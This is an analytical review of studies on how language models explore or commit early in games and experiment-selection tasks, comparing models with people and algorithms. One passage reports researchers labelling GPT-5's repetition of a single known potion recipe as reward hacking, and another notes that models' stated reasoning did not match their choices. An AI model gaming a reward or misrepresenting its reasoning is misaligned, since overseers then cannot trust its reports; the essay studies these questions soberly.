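*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game with recipes that no player could know in advance. In each round, the player chooses one of six potions and then picks two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills with the potion if the sequence is right and stays empty otherwise. With four ingredients to choose from, a two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences and a four-ingredient potion has 24.

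Players make two practice attempts at each potion, then 144 attempts at potions they choose themselves. The game ends with a test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes players can work out from the others. The researchers didn't mention the test in advance or pay anyone for learning recipes. They compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model.

The table gives the share of correct attempts while learning and on the six familiar potions in the test. The last column is calculated from the published entropy scores, which measure how evenly a player spread its choices. A value of 3 means the choices were as spread out as if the player had picked three potions equally often.

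| Player | Correct while learning | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time | Effective number of potions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.87 | 0.22 | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 94% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 93% | 1.1 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 35% | 4.1 |

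People scored lower while learning than on the test because they kept attempting potions they couldn't yet make. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B typically found one recipe and repeated it, so they scored high while learning but made about one potion in six on the test. In at least half of its runs, GPT-5 succeeded on all 144 free attempts. In those runs, it must almost always have found a recipe during practice, and afterwards it never risked failing in order to learn another.

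It had more than enough attempts to do so. In the example Molinaro and colleagues print, four potions need two ingredients and two need four. Working through the possible orders would take at most 96 attempts. The average would be about 51, which would leave most of the 144 attempts for making potions with known recipes.

Whether GPT-5 exploited prematurely depends on the players' objective, which the instructions didn't state. If the aim was to fill as many flasks as possible, a player who knew one recipe had nothing to gain by looking for more, but if it was to learn the recipes, GPT-5 stopped exploring far too early. Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's behaviour reward hacking. People evidently treated learning as worthwhile even without a promised reward.

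Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion, but it had no reward to exploit, so this was perseveration rather than exploitation. It nearly always chose the first potion on the list, and in at least half of its runs it never made any potion. A player who never repeated a failed order would have found all six recipes within 96 attempts, so Claude must have tried the same wrong orders many times. When the researchers presented the same game as one about acrobatic moves, Claude's score while learning rose to 0.45, so the wording accounted for much of the failure.

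Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, explored this game well. It repeated potions about as often as people did, learned nearly every recipe and beat the human average on the familiar potions. It scored 0.09 on the two new potions, compared with 0.15 for people, but that difference could be due to chance. Its runs varied much less than people did, and it spread its choices slightly less evenly, but neither difference suggests that it committed too early.

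### Reasoning, memory and a newer model

Because GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, these results support only limited conclusions about the model. In a further test, Molinaro and colleagues told three models to reason step by step in at most 100 words before each answer.

| Model with brief reasoning | Correct while learning | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time | Effective number of potions chosen |
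|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79 | 1.00 | 30% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.38 | 69% | 2.1 |

Qwen3 32B explored more and doubled its test score, though it still did much worse than people. GPT-5 became even more likely to repeat the same potion. Brief reasoning therefore doesn't reliably stop models from committing early, and it can make a model stick more consistently to a strategy it has already adopted. But the experiment doesn't show what GPT-5 would do with extended reasoning, because 100 words is far less than thinking models usually write and the model couldn't read its earlier reasoning in later rounds.

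The researchers also checked whether people explored differently from the models because they remember less. Many people tested ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, so they only had to remember how far they had got. The models rarely did this. When the researchers cut the models' history to the last 12, 24, 48 or 120 rounds, most models made more mistakes but chose potions in much the same way. A longer memory therefore doesn't explain why GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B settled on one potion.

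People played the game on a website, whereas the models played in text. To remove this difference, Molinaro and colleagues had the newer GPT-5.4 play on the website, with medium reasoning effort. It scored 0.27 while learning and 0.18 on the test, and it tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked. In at least half of its runs, it never made a potion. The result counts against the idea that the text format caused the gap, but GPT-5.4 also had to read the screen, and misreading it could have lowered its scores.

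A second game gave players a clear objective, so the researchers could compare their behaviour with the optimum. Players earned a point for each fishing net they filled with one kind of animal, and lost the contents of the net if they switched to another kind. The offers changed over time, so it was sometimes best to abandon a half-full net. The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This threshold would be 0 for the best possible player. It averaged 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.7 for Qwen3 32B and 4.6 for GPT-5, so all of them kept their nets too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

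GPT-5 and Claude were more persistent than people, even when persistence lost them points. But the players could see all three offers in every round, so they had no need to explore. Their mistake was holding on to a goal for too long, which can happen even to someone who knows all the alternatives.

### Finding a hidden causal rule

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave players an explicit question: which of four objects are "nexioms", the only objects that can switch on a machine, and which rule does the machine follow? The machine needs at least one nexiom on it under the "any" rule and all of them at once under the "all" rule. Players can test any combination of objects and stop testing when they like, and then they have to answer.

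Each object either is or isn't a nexiom, and there are two possible rules, which makes 2⁴ × 2 = 32 explanations. A test has only two outcomes, on or off, so at best it halves the number of explanations left. "All" rules are harder because most combinations leave the machine off. A success is also less informative, because if the machine switches on with objects A and B, the cause could be A alone, B alone or both together.

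The table shows how many players identified both the nexioms and the rule. A different group of 51 people played under each rule, and each model played 24 games per rule.

| Player | "Any" rule | "All" rule | Average tests in solved "all" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
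| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under the harder rule and used slightly fewer tests. GPT-5 mini did about as well as people. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the "top humans" under this rule. They define top humans as the participants who got everything right, so a model could at best match them, and only by making no mistakes.

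The exact size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain. The model played six arrangements four times each at a sampling temperature of zero, so its 24 games provide less independent evidence than games by 24 different people would. But there is no sign that GPT-5 explored too little.

The weaker models seem to have failed in different ways. In the games they solved, o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model used fewer tests than people, which suggests that they tended to stop early and were sometimes lucky. In other games, they may have stopped while several explanations were still possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash used more tests than people in the games it solved but still failed in most of its games, so its problem was more likely poorly chosen tests or misread results than stopping early.

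People apparently learn more from a result when it answers a question they have just asked. Under the "all" rule, 69 per cent of participants who chose their own tests identified the nexioms, compared with 45 per cent of those who only watched another player's tests and so had exactly the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 per cent of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues write that language models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, but the model chose the tests in all 288 of their model games, so they had no games without that choice for comparison.

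GPT-5's success in the nexiom game contrasts with its play in the potion game. In the nexiom game, it had a question to answer and took about 41 seconds per test in the "all" games it solved. In the potion game, it had no stated objective and almost no reasoning time. Either difference could explain the contrast, and no experiment has yet varied them separately in the same game. But a general inability to explore can't be why GPT-5 committed early to one potion.

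### Long games without instructions

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested people and language models on longer tasks, which make greater demands on memory. Players spent dozens of steps working out the hidden rules of a grid, a code and an alien species. The 33 people averaged 26.5 points, and the best of five models averaged 14.3. The researchers attribute many of the failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck on its first assumptions. Giving the model GLM-4.5 more steps didn't reliably improve its scores, but it made better use of the extra steps if it periodically cleared its history and reread its own notes.

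More recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games launched in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. In one game, clicking a square changes its colour, and the player has to make a group of squares match a pattern encoded in the squares beside them. The 64-by-64 screen has 4,096 places to click. Later levels add rules, such as clicks that also change neighbouring squares.

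The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. A score of 100 per cent is the human standard. The score is a demanding measure of exploration because every action spent finding out how the game works counts against the player.

Models score much higher inside purpose-built systems than on their own. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the 25 public games from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent. NVIDIA (2026) raised the newer Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent with an agent system called AVO. On a separate set of games that is not fully public, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The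 same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different connection called a Provider Adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026). In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with such an adapter.

| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Model alone | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OPINE-World | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Model alone | 30% |
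| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard software with notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the sets of games and the settings differ. But they show that some systems built on language models can match people at exploring an unfamiliar game. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition for systems that can run offline, with 72.56 per cent.

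### Memory and exploration in ARC-AGI-3

A large part of the gap was due to memory. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's earlier reasoning available in later turns and to compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

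These settings don't tell the model how to play or give it a reason to explore. A model that can't see why it tried something has to work out its theory of the game again from the record of moves, and may repeat experiments. This can look like a lack of curiosity. GPT-6 Astra's higher score with a Provider Adapter illustrates that a test measures the surrounding software as well as the model, but it doesn't by itself show that memory made the difference.

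OPINE-World provides evidence of a separate weakness in exploration. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write a description of the game in plain language and a program that predicts what each action will do. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. The system also records what happened each time an action was applied to a type of object in a particular situation, and uses the record to decide what to test next. If effect e has occurred C(e) times in n tries, and m effects are possible, the estimated probability of e is

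q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n)

The uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) divided by its maximum, log m. With two possible effects, an object that nobody has clicked scores 1. After ten clicks with the same effect, the score falls to about 0.41. If five clicks had one effect and five had the other, the score is 1 again. The games involve no randomness, so mixed results mean the outcome depends on something the program has missed. The system looks for that missing factor and passes the remaining uncertain cases to the model to explore.

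Without this component, the score fell from 78.4 to 58.2 per cent, and the system completed 12 games instead of 20. In two games it repeated similar sequences of moves and left other interactions untested, and in another it never properly worked out what a button did. One missed interaction can block every later level, however well the agent understands the rest of the game. This behaviour is close to premature exploitation as measured in the bandit studies, because the agent kept to familiar actions when an untried one would have been worth far more.

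Even so, OPINE-World without its directed exploration component scored far above the 1.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8 alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the system, such as its written notes, program and planning. For this model, failures of memory, reasoning and exploration all contributed to the gap between the bare score and the human standard, but the experiment can't assign an exact share to each because the system's parts work together.

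Courtis and colleagues also tried replacing the uncertainty scores with occasional random actions, as in epsilon-greedy. The random actions didn't produce useful evidence and often disrupted plans that would have worked. In some games, though, targeted exploration led the system to investigate details that had nothing to do with the goal. A player who doesn't yet know the goal often can't tell which details are irrelevant.

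## What an uncertainty bonus explains and what it leaves out

Many language models seem to choose like a player with no uncertainty bonus. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to the four-machine game, the bonus weight φ was negative for every model. But a missing bonus may not fully explain early commitment, and giving uncertainty more weight may not be enough to make an agent explore properly.

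A bonus can change a choice only if the agent considers the uncertain option, recognises that the option is uncertain, and treats that uncertainty as a reason to choose it. If the agent fails at any of these steps, it keeps to familiar options and the fitted bonus is low.

### One low number, several causes

The two machines in the softmax example had estimated payoffs of 60 and 55, with uncertainties of 2 and 8. A player with a β of 0.2 and a φ of 1 chooses the second machine 55 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when one step goes wrong.

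| Player | Chance of choosing the second machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 55% |
| Overlooks the second machine half the time | 27% |
| Considers both machines but believes they are equally uncertain | 27% |
| Knows which machine is more uncertain but gives this no weight | 27% |

An analyst who saw only these choices would infer a φ of about zero in all three faulty cases. More data could identify the player who overlooks the second machine, because that player would sometimes miss it even when it was clearly better. The other two faults are harder to tell apart because the formula multiplies φ by the analyst's calculation of uncertainty, which may be quite different from the player's own estimate.

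Zhang and colleagues call their method a "projection framework", meaning that the fitted values are the ones that best reproduce an agent's choices, whatever process produced those choices. They do not assume that a language model calculates an uncertainty and multiplies it by φ.

The fitting works well when players follow the formula. For 100 simulated players with an average φ of 0.879, the estimate was 0.872. It is less reliable for players that work differently. When the researchers increased the exploration bonus in the UCB algorithm, the fitted β fell steadily, which would normally mean more random choices, but UCB makes no random choices. The fit counted part of UCB's deliberate preference for little-tried machines as randomness, and the same could happen with a language model.

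More detailed formulas can separate some of the causes. For their button game, Guiomar and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for memory, for how closely presses follow the evidence, for repeating the last press and for noticing which buttons are unavailable. They started from the best possible player and changed one term at a time. Weakening the link between evidence and presses lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, and ignoring which buttons were unavailable lowered it by 5, so two unrelated faults can do similar damage.

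The researchers could also predict the choices of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, well from its internal activity. In the game where more reasoning led the model to switch its choice, this activity moved from a pattern typical of choosing the first button to one typical of choosing the second. With little reasoning, it stayed near the first pattern. The fitted formula had predicted both results. This is a correlation in a single game, and the researchers say they did not try to find the formula's variables inside the model.

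### Which step fails

A more direct approach is to help the agent with one step and see whether its choices improve. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with Google's Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models from 2024. The prompt named every button, and each game lasted 50 rounds. With ten buttons, the largest version (27 billion parameters) tried about 65 per cent of them when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 25 per cent when it didn't.

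When the researchers had the agent try every button at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so it could choose sensibly once it had a result for each option. That test does not show why the model left buttons untried, so they also told it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result.

The model's calculations identified the correct button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it still usually chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (58 per cent) and seldom the one with the highest score (21 per cent). Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on a correct calculation a knowing–doing gap.

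Other models fail earlier, when they calculate the bonus. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models trained on bandit games. Early in training, the models wrote the correct UCB formula but miscalculated it. Later they used a similar rule and often got its logarithm wrong. A model that gets the bonus wrong can pick the wrong machine even if it otherwise follows the rule.

Overlooking options can't explain every case either. The agents in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* had only two peers to choose from, with both peers' records in the prompt, and still settled on one within a few rounds. Evidently, the step that fails depends on the model and the task.

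### Choosing experiments from thousands of combinations

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the missing-bonus explanation. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of experiments that chemists and biologists had already carried out. The tasks were to improve two chemical reactions, two proteins, a metal catalyst, a material for solar cells and short, self-assembling chains of amino acids.

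In one task, each experiment combined one of 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, which makes 1,728 possible experiments. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed five experiments and received their results from a table of completed experiments. It therefore tested 50 experiments, about 3 per cent of the total. The other tasks also had ten rounds, with 3 to 10 experiments per round. The researchers ran every combination of model, task and setting 15 times.

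The first step is harder in this task than in a bandit game. The prompt lists the bases, ligands and other components, but not the 1,728 combinations. A statistical algorithm can score every combination, but a language model has to put together its five candidates itself, so it can consider an uncertain combination only if it generates it.

To separate value from uncertainty, Akke and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested candidate from similar ones already tested. Its predictions are less certain for candidates that differ more from anything tested so far. For each candidate x, it gives an expected result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), both on a standard scale. The researchers then fitted this rule to the choices:

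P(choose x) = exp{Vμ(x) + Uσ(x)} / (the sum of the same expression over the alternatives)

V measures how strongly the player follows expected results, and U measures how strongly it prefers uncertain candidates. The rule is the softmax rule with V in place of β and U in place of β × φ. Comparing each choice with all of the more than 100,000 candidates would have been impractical, so the researchers compared it with 64 candidates drawn at random.

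The models strongly avoided uncertainty. When they reasoned before choosing and had no information about what the components really were, U was between −2.9 and −2.6. If two candidates had the same expected result but one was a standard deviation more uncertain, the models were 13 to 19 times less likely to choose the more uncertain one. They avoided uncertainty more than any of the algorithms that predict results, including one that always picks the candidate with the best predicted result.

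However, the rule has no term for staying close to earlier choices. A candidate that resembles a tested one has a low σ, so a player that only varies its earlier experiments will have a negative U even if it never considers uncertainty. Akke and colleagues' other results suggest that this is much of what happened.

### What the models wrote about exploring

The models often wrote about exploring. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, classified the hypotheses in their reasoning as reasons to exploit, explore or avoid something. About 40 per cent were exploratory, and 92 per cent of the reasoning texts contained at least one exploratory hypothesis. The models also acted on these hypotheses in a limited sense, since 94 per cent of them mentioned at least one component used in the next set of experiments.

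These figures are weaker evidence of exploration than they appear. The prompt told the models to test hypotheses "to maximize discovery potential", so some of their talk of exploring may repeat the instructions. A model also counts as acting on an exploratory hypothesis when it tests a new ligand but copies the base, solvent, temperature and concentration from its best earlier experiment, changing only one of five components.

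Akke and colleagues therefore measured exploration directly, in three ways. Novelty is the share of a candidate's components that differ from those of the most similar candidate already tested. It is 0.2 in the new ligand example. Rarity is higher when a candidate uses components that the model has seldom tried. Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all listed components that the model has tried at least once.

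GPT-5-mini also rated how much each reasoning text leaned towards exploring, from 0 to 1. After the researchers adjusted for exploring being easier early on, this rating was unrelated to novelty or rarity and only weakly related to coverage gain. When a model wrote that it would explore more, its experiments were about as close to the old ones as before.

Unreliable ratings could also produce this result. Two other models' ratings correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.71 to 0.84, but the researchers checked this for only one model on one task. A better reason to trust the ratings is that they predicted exploration in other versions of the experiment, when the models had help from a statistical tool. The researchers conclude that the models "sincerely intend to explore", but written reasoning can't establish this, because what a model writes may not be what determines its choice.

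There is some evidence that the models could not tell where they lacked information. The researchers compared how undecided the reasoning seemed about each component with how little data there was on it, and found a correlation of only about 0.1. They acknowledge that the correlation may be low because GPT-5-mini misread the texts or because their measure of uncertainty was flawed.

### A tool, an instruction and a missing history

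If the language models can't find the uncertain candidates themselves, a tool that finds them should help. Akke and colleagues gave them a program that fits a statistical model to the results so far and returns the highest-ranked untested candidates. The language models can set the program to rank candidates by expected result alone, by expected result plus an uncertainty bonus, or by expected improvement over the best result so far. They can also have it include or exclude particular components.

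With the tool, the models' U rose about halfway to the level of the algorithms that account for uncertainty. Their ratings for exploratory intent now went with more novelty, rarity and coverage. But their candidates were only about as novel as those of the algorithm that ignores uncertainty, and their results did not reliably improve.

It is hard to tell which step the tool fixed. The tool calculates the uncertainty, but it also suggests candidates that the model might never have generated, and it can add the bonus itself. The improvement could mean that the model cannot estimate uncertainty, but the tool would also help a model that misses most of the candidates.

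If the only problem is that the model gives uncertainty too little weight, telling it to consider uncertainty should help. In another test, Akke and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to consider every candidate's likely result and how much it would reduce uncertainty. Novelty and rarity did not change measurably. U rose slightly, by 0.04 to 0.44, when the models had no information about the components, but did not clearly change when they had it. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one wording.

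Instructions work better in some simpler games. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), warning models about bias and telling them to explore made them try significantly more of the options, although the size of the effect varied greatly with the model, the task and the names of the options. A bandit prompt lists every option, so a model told to try neglected ones can easily find them. When there are thousands of unlisted combinations, the model must first work out which ones it has neglected. That may be why the instruction had so little effect in Akke and colleagues' tasks, but no experiment has varied only the number of options.

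The largest change came from removing the in-context history. In this version, the model could no longer see the list of tested candidates and their results and learned from them only through the tool. The program's options to include or exclude components were also switched off.

| Setup | Preference for uncertain candidates (U) | Does stated intent predict novelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower than every algorithm that predicts results | No |
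| Reasoning and the tool | About halfway to the uncertainty-aware algorithms | Yes |
| Reasoning and the tool, without the history | Similar to Thompson sampling | Yes, more strongly |

### Context-stickiness

Akke and colleagues call the underlying tendency to choose candidates close to those already listed in the prompt context-stickiness. This is not perseveration, because the rules excluded tested candidates and so prevented the models from repeating a choice, but the models could keep choosing candidates similar to any earlier one.

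Context-stickiness resembles a bias that Schmied and colleagues found in the smallest Gemma 2 model. When one button appeared many times in the history, that model pressed it again 96 per cent of the time, even if its rewards were low. The largest version did so 14 per cent of the time, though it still favoured the best button it had tried. Akke and colleagues found stickiness in all five of their much newer models, most strongly in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

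Models that reasoned stayed even closer to their earlier experiments than models that answered directly. The fitted U suggests the opposite pattern, since models without reasoning avoided uncertainty at least as much as directed evolution, an algorithm that randomly changes one component of the best candidate.

Stickiness may also explain why language models searched no worse when given shuffled results from past experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu reported this finding in 2025, and it suggests that the models ignored the results. Akke and colleagues point out that shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a context-sticky model would keep searching near them whatever the results were.

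### Overreacting to new results

A model might stay close to familiar candidates because it keeps its initial beliefs and ignores the evidence. Akke and colleagues tested this by tracking how the models' beliefs changed. For each component, GPT-5-mini estimated from a model's reasoning how likely that model thought each option was to be part of the best candidate.

Their test relies on the fact that rational players cannot predict the direction in which their own beliefs will move. A player who expects the next result to make ligand A look better should already think better of ligand A. It follows that beliefs should, on average, move only as much as uncertainty falls. With π for the list of probabilities, the two quantities for one update are

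movement = the sum of (new π − old π)²

fall in uncertainty = (the sum of new π²) − (the sum of old π²)

Suppose a player thinks two ligands are equally likely to be the best, and a result shifts the probabilities to 80 and 20 per cent. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, and uncertainty also falls by 0.18. If the next result returns the player to 50–50, the total movement is 0.36 but uncertainty has not fallen overall. A player whose beliefs keep swinging like this is reading too much into each result. A player who clings to an initial opinion shows too little movement.

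The models' beliefs moved too much for every model, with all three amounts of background information, and on every task in this analysis, which left out the metal catalyst. The first set of results shifted beliefs about three times as much as later ones. A second test, which checks whether strong beliefs tend to weaken afterwards, also showed too much movement, as did the beliefs that the researchers inferred from the models' choices.

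Errors in estimating beliefs also look like overreaction, because they make beliefs appear to jump around. Akke and colleagues corrected both tests for this. When they simulated a perfectly rational player and added such errors, only the uncorrected tests showed overreaction.

Overreacting to payouts can weaken exploration even in a player who gives uncertainty a normal weight. In the earlier example, one payout reduced the uncertainty about a machine from 8 to about 3.6, with a payout variance of 16. A player who wrongly assumed a variance of 4 would think the uncertainty had fallen to 1.9. The player's bonus would then be about half what it should be, even though φ, the weight on uncertainty, is still 1. An analyst who used the correct variance would underestimate φ.

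Models don't overreact in every task. Guiomar and colleagues found that some weak players gave too much weight to early evidence and others forgot it too quickly. In the game with four drifting machines, the models seemed slow to detect changes in payoffs. Akke and colleagues' finding applies to short searches with few results, where the player learns little from each result about the thousands of candidates left.

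### Whether the tool does the exploring

Removing the history may have increased exploration by leading the model to follow the tool's recommendations, since the tool became its only source of information about past results. If the tool ranks candidates with an uncertainty bonus, the choices will look exploratory even if the language model has no ability to explore.

Akke and colleagues reply that the model can still apply its own preferences because it chooses the ranking method and the final candidates. They add that the link between stated intent and actual exploration was stronger without the history, which they take as a sign that the model's behaviour had changed, not just its options.

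They also tested whether the missing history or the missing filters caused the difference. They had switched off the filters because a model without the history couldn't see which components it had already excluded, so it kept excluding the same ones. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they compared all four combinations of history and filters. The table shows how much U changed from the standard setup when the models had no information about the components, with 95 per cent intervals.

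| | Filters available | No filters |
|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | Standard setup (U from −2.09 to −1.59) | +0.04 to +0.48 |
| No history in the prompt | +0.43 to +1.27 | +0.48 to +1.40 |

Removing the history raised U substantially whether or not the filters were available, and removing only the filters had a smaller effect. Having the history in the prompt therefore makes the models favour familiar candidates even though the tool offers others.

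The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because all four setups include the tool. The stronger link with stated intent doesn't settle it either, because a model that writes about exploring may ask the tool for a ranking with an uncertainty bonus, and the tool then supplies the exploratory candidates. The experiment shows that a language model and a statistical tool together explore more when the model can't see past results, but not that the model can then find uncertain candidates by itself.

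"Restored" is also a strong word for the change in novelty. In the standard setup, the models' novelty was 0.20 to 0.32 below that of random choice, and removing the history and the filters raised it by 0.03 to 0.06. Random choice is a poor target, since UCB's novelty was also about 0.15 below it, but the models probably still explored somewhat less than UCB.

The extra exploration also didn't reliably lead to better results. When the models had the filters and full information about the components, they scored slightly worse without the history. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) also found, in a different search system, that nearly every restriction on access to the history reduced performance, and that removing past observations did more harm than removing the agent's summary of its beliefs. Past results may lead a model to favour familiar options, but the model also needs them to identify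 what works.

Akke and colleagues call the failure to explore a competence gap. The models they tested explored less than standard algorithms, but this was not necessarily premature in every task, because exploring more did not consistently improve results. The study also had no human participants, so we cannot tell from it whether a chemist with the same 50 experiments would have searched more widely.

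### What lies outside the formula

An uncertainty bonus is most useful for describing choices among known options whose uncertainty the analyst can calculate. Even for these choices, a larger bonus is not always better. In the button game, for example, a preference for uncertain buttons would have wasted presses.

The formula assigns a probability to every option on a list, but it does not explain how an agent comes up with new options. In *Little Alchemy 2*, GPT-4o already favoured neglected elements, and a larger bonus would not have improved its judgement of which combinations would be useful. Akke and colleagues' tasks fall between this game and a bandit, since the components are known but the model has to assemble the options.

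A fixed bonus also can't determine when an agent should stop exploring, because it doesn't depend on how many plays remain. An untried machine is as uncertain with two plays left as with ten, but it may be worth trying only in the longer game. The formula also always selects some option, so it can't describe the household agents that quit with most of their steps unused, or the players in the nexiom game who answered while several explanations were still possible.

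Finally, the formula adds the bonus to an estimated value, so someone must first decide what counts as valuable. The potion game's instructions gave no goal, so no setting of φ could have determined whether GPT-5 should fill flasks or learn recipes.

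## Prior knowledge and reward training as causes of early commitment

A fitted uncertainty bonus can show that an agent passes over uncertain options, but not why. Researchers have proposed that the model may trust what the options' names suggest, may fail to act on its own reasoning, or may have learned in training to finish tasks without exploring first.

### What the options are called

A language model reads the names of a bandit's arms, which UCB and Thompson sampling ignore. *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026) kept the payoffs of a three-armed bandit at 75, 50 and 25 points and changed only the labels. In the main version the payoffs had no noise, so a single play showed exactly what an arm was worth. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt listed how often the model had chosen each arm and the arm's average payoff.

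Some labels stated a rank, such as "Highest Reward" or "Lowest Reward". Others were adjectives, from "excellent" to "awful", or drew on general knowledge. In one game, the model recommended clothes and might have to choose between a tank top and a flannel shirt for a customer in a cold climate. Random six-character strings served as a neutral comparison. The researchers gave the best-sounding label to the best arm in the helpful version and to the worst arm in the misleading one.

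The table shows regret in the clothing game as a share of what a player would lose by choosing the worst arm in every round. UCB's regret is 0.15 because it tries each arm once and then stays with the best.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
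| Adjectives, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| General knowledge, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

With random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini tried all three arms and did about as well as UCB. With misleading ranks, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round of all ten games. Gemini mostly resisted the ranks and adjectives, possibly because it could reason at any length while the other two were limited to 150 tokens. But Gemini did badly when the misleading names drew on knowledge about clothing. Ten games per condition are too few to interpret small differences, but Qwen3-32B's gaps are too large to be due to chance.

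Helpful labels could improve a model's score very little. UCB loses 75 of a possible 500 points by trying all three arms, so a perfect first guess would beat it by only 0.15 of the total. A wrong guess that the model never checks can do worse than UCB by up to 0.85 of the total.

Trusting a label can be reasonable, however. Suppose a player has chosen "Highest Reward" once and has nine plays left. The player doesn't know what a good payoff looks like, but knows that the best and worst arms differ by 50 points and that the labels are either right or reversed. Trying "Lowest Reward" once loses 50 points if the labels are right, but gains 50 points on each of the nine plays if they are reversed. The test is worthwhile unless the player is more than 90 per cent sure that the labels are right. That much confidence may be reasonable when a label states the rank outright, but it is hard to defend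 when the label is only an adjective. The researchers treat any influence of the names as a departure from good play, which goes too far because names often carry information.

Gemini made a clearer error in one game, where the customer was in a cold climate. The flannel shirt had scored 25 points and a midweight T-shirt 50, and the model had never tried the tank top, which would have scored 75. The warmest item had already scored less than a lighter one, contrary to what the names suggested. Yet the model dismissed the tank top in its reasoning as "objectively the worst choice" and went back to the flannel shirt in the next round.

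### Gains, losses and warnings

The researchers also subtracted 100 points from every payoff, which leaves the differences between the arms unchanged. The models explored much more. OLMo's regret with misleading ranks fell from 1.00 to 0.38 in the clothing game. In the plain bandit task with helpful ranks, Qwen3-32B went from trying only one arm per game to trying all three.

In a further test, the researchers forced the first choice and set its payoff between −2 and 2. OLMo and Qwen3-32B were much more likely to switch after a negative payoff, but Gemini did so only with the general-knowledge labels in the clothing game. A player who expects an unknown arm to pay about zero would also stay after a gain and leave after a loss. The researchers suggest that models pick up such expectations from their training text. If so, a model that receives only positive rewards may settle on the first option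 it tries, even if it is a poor one.

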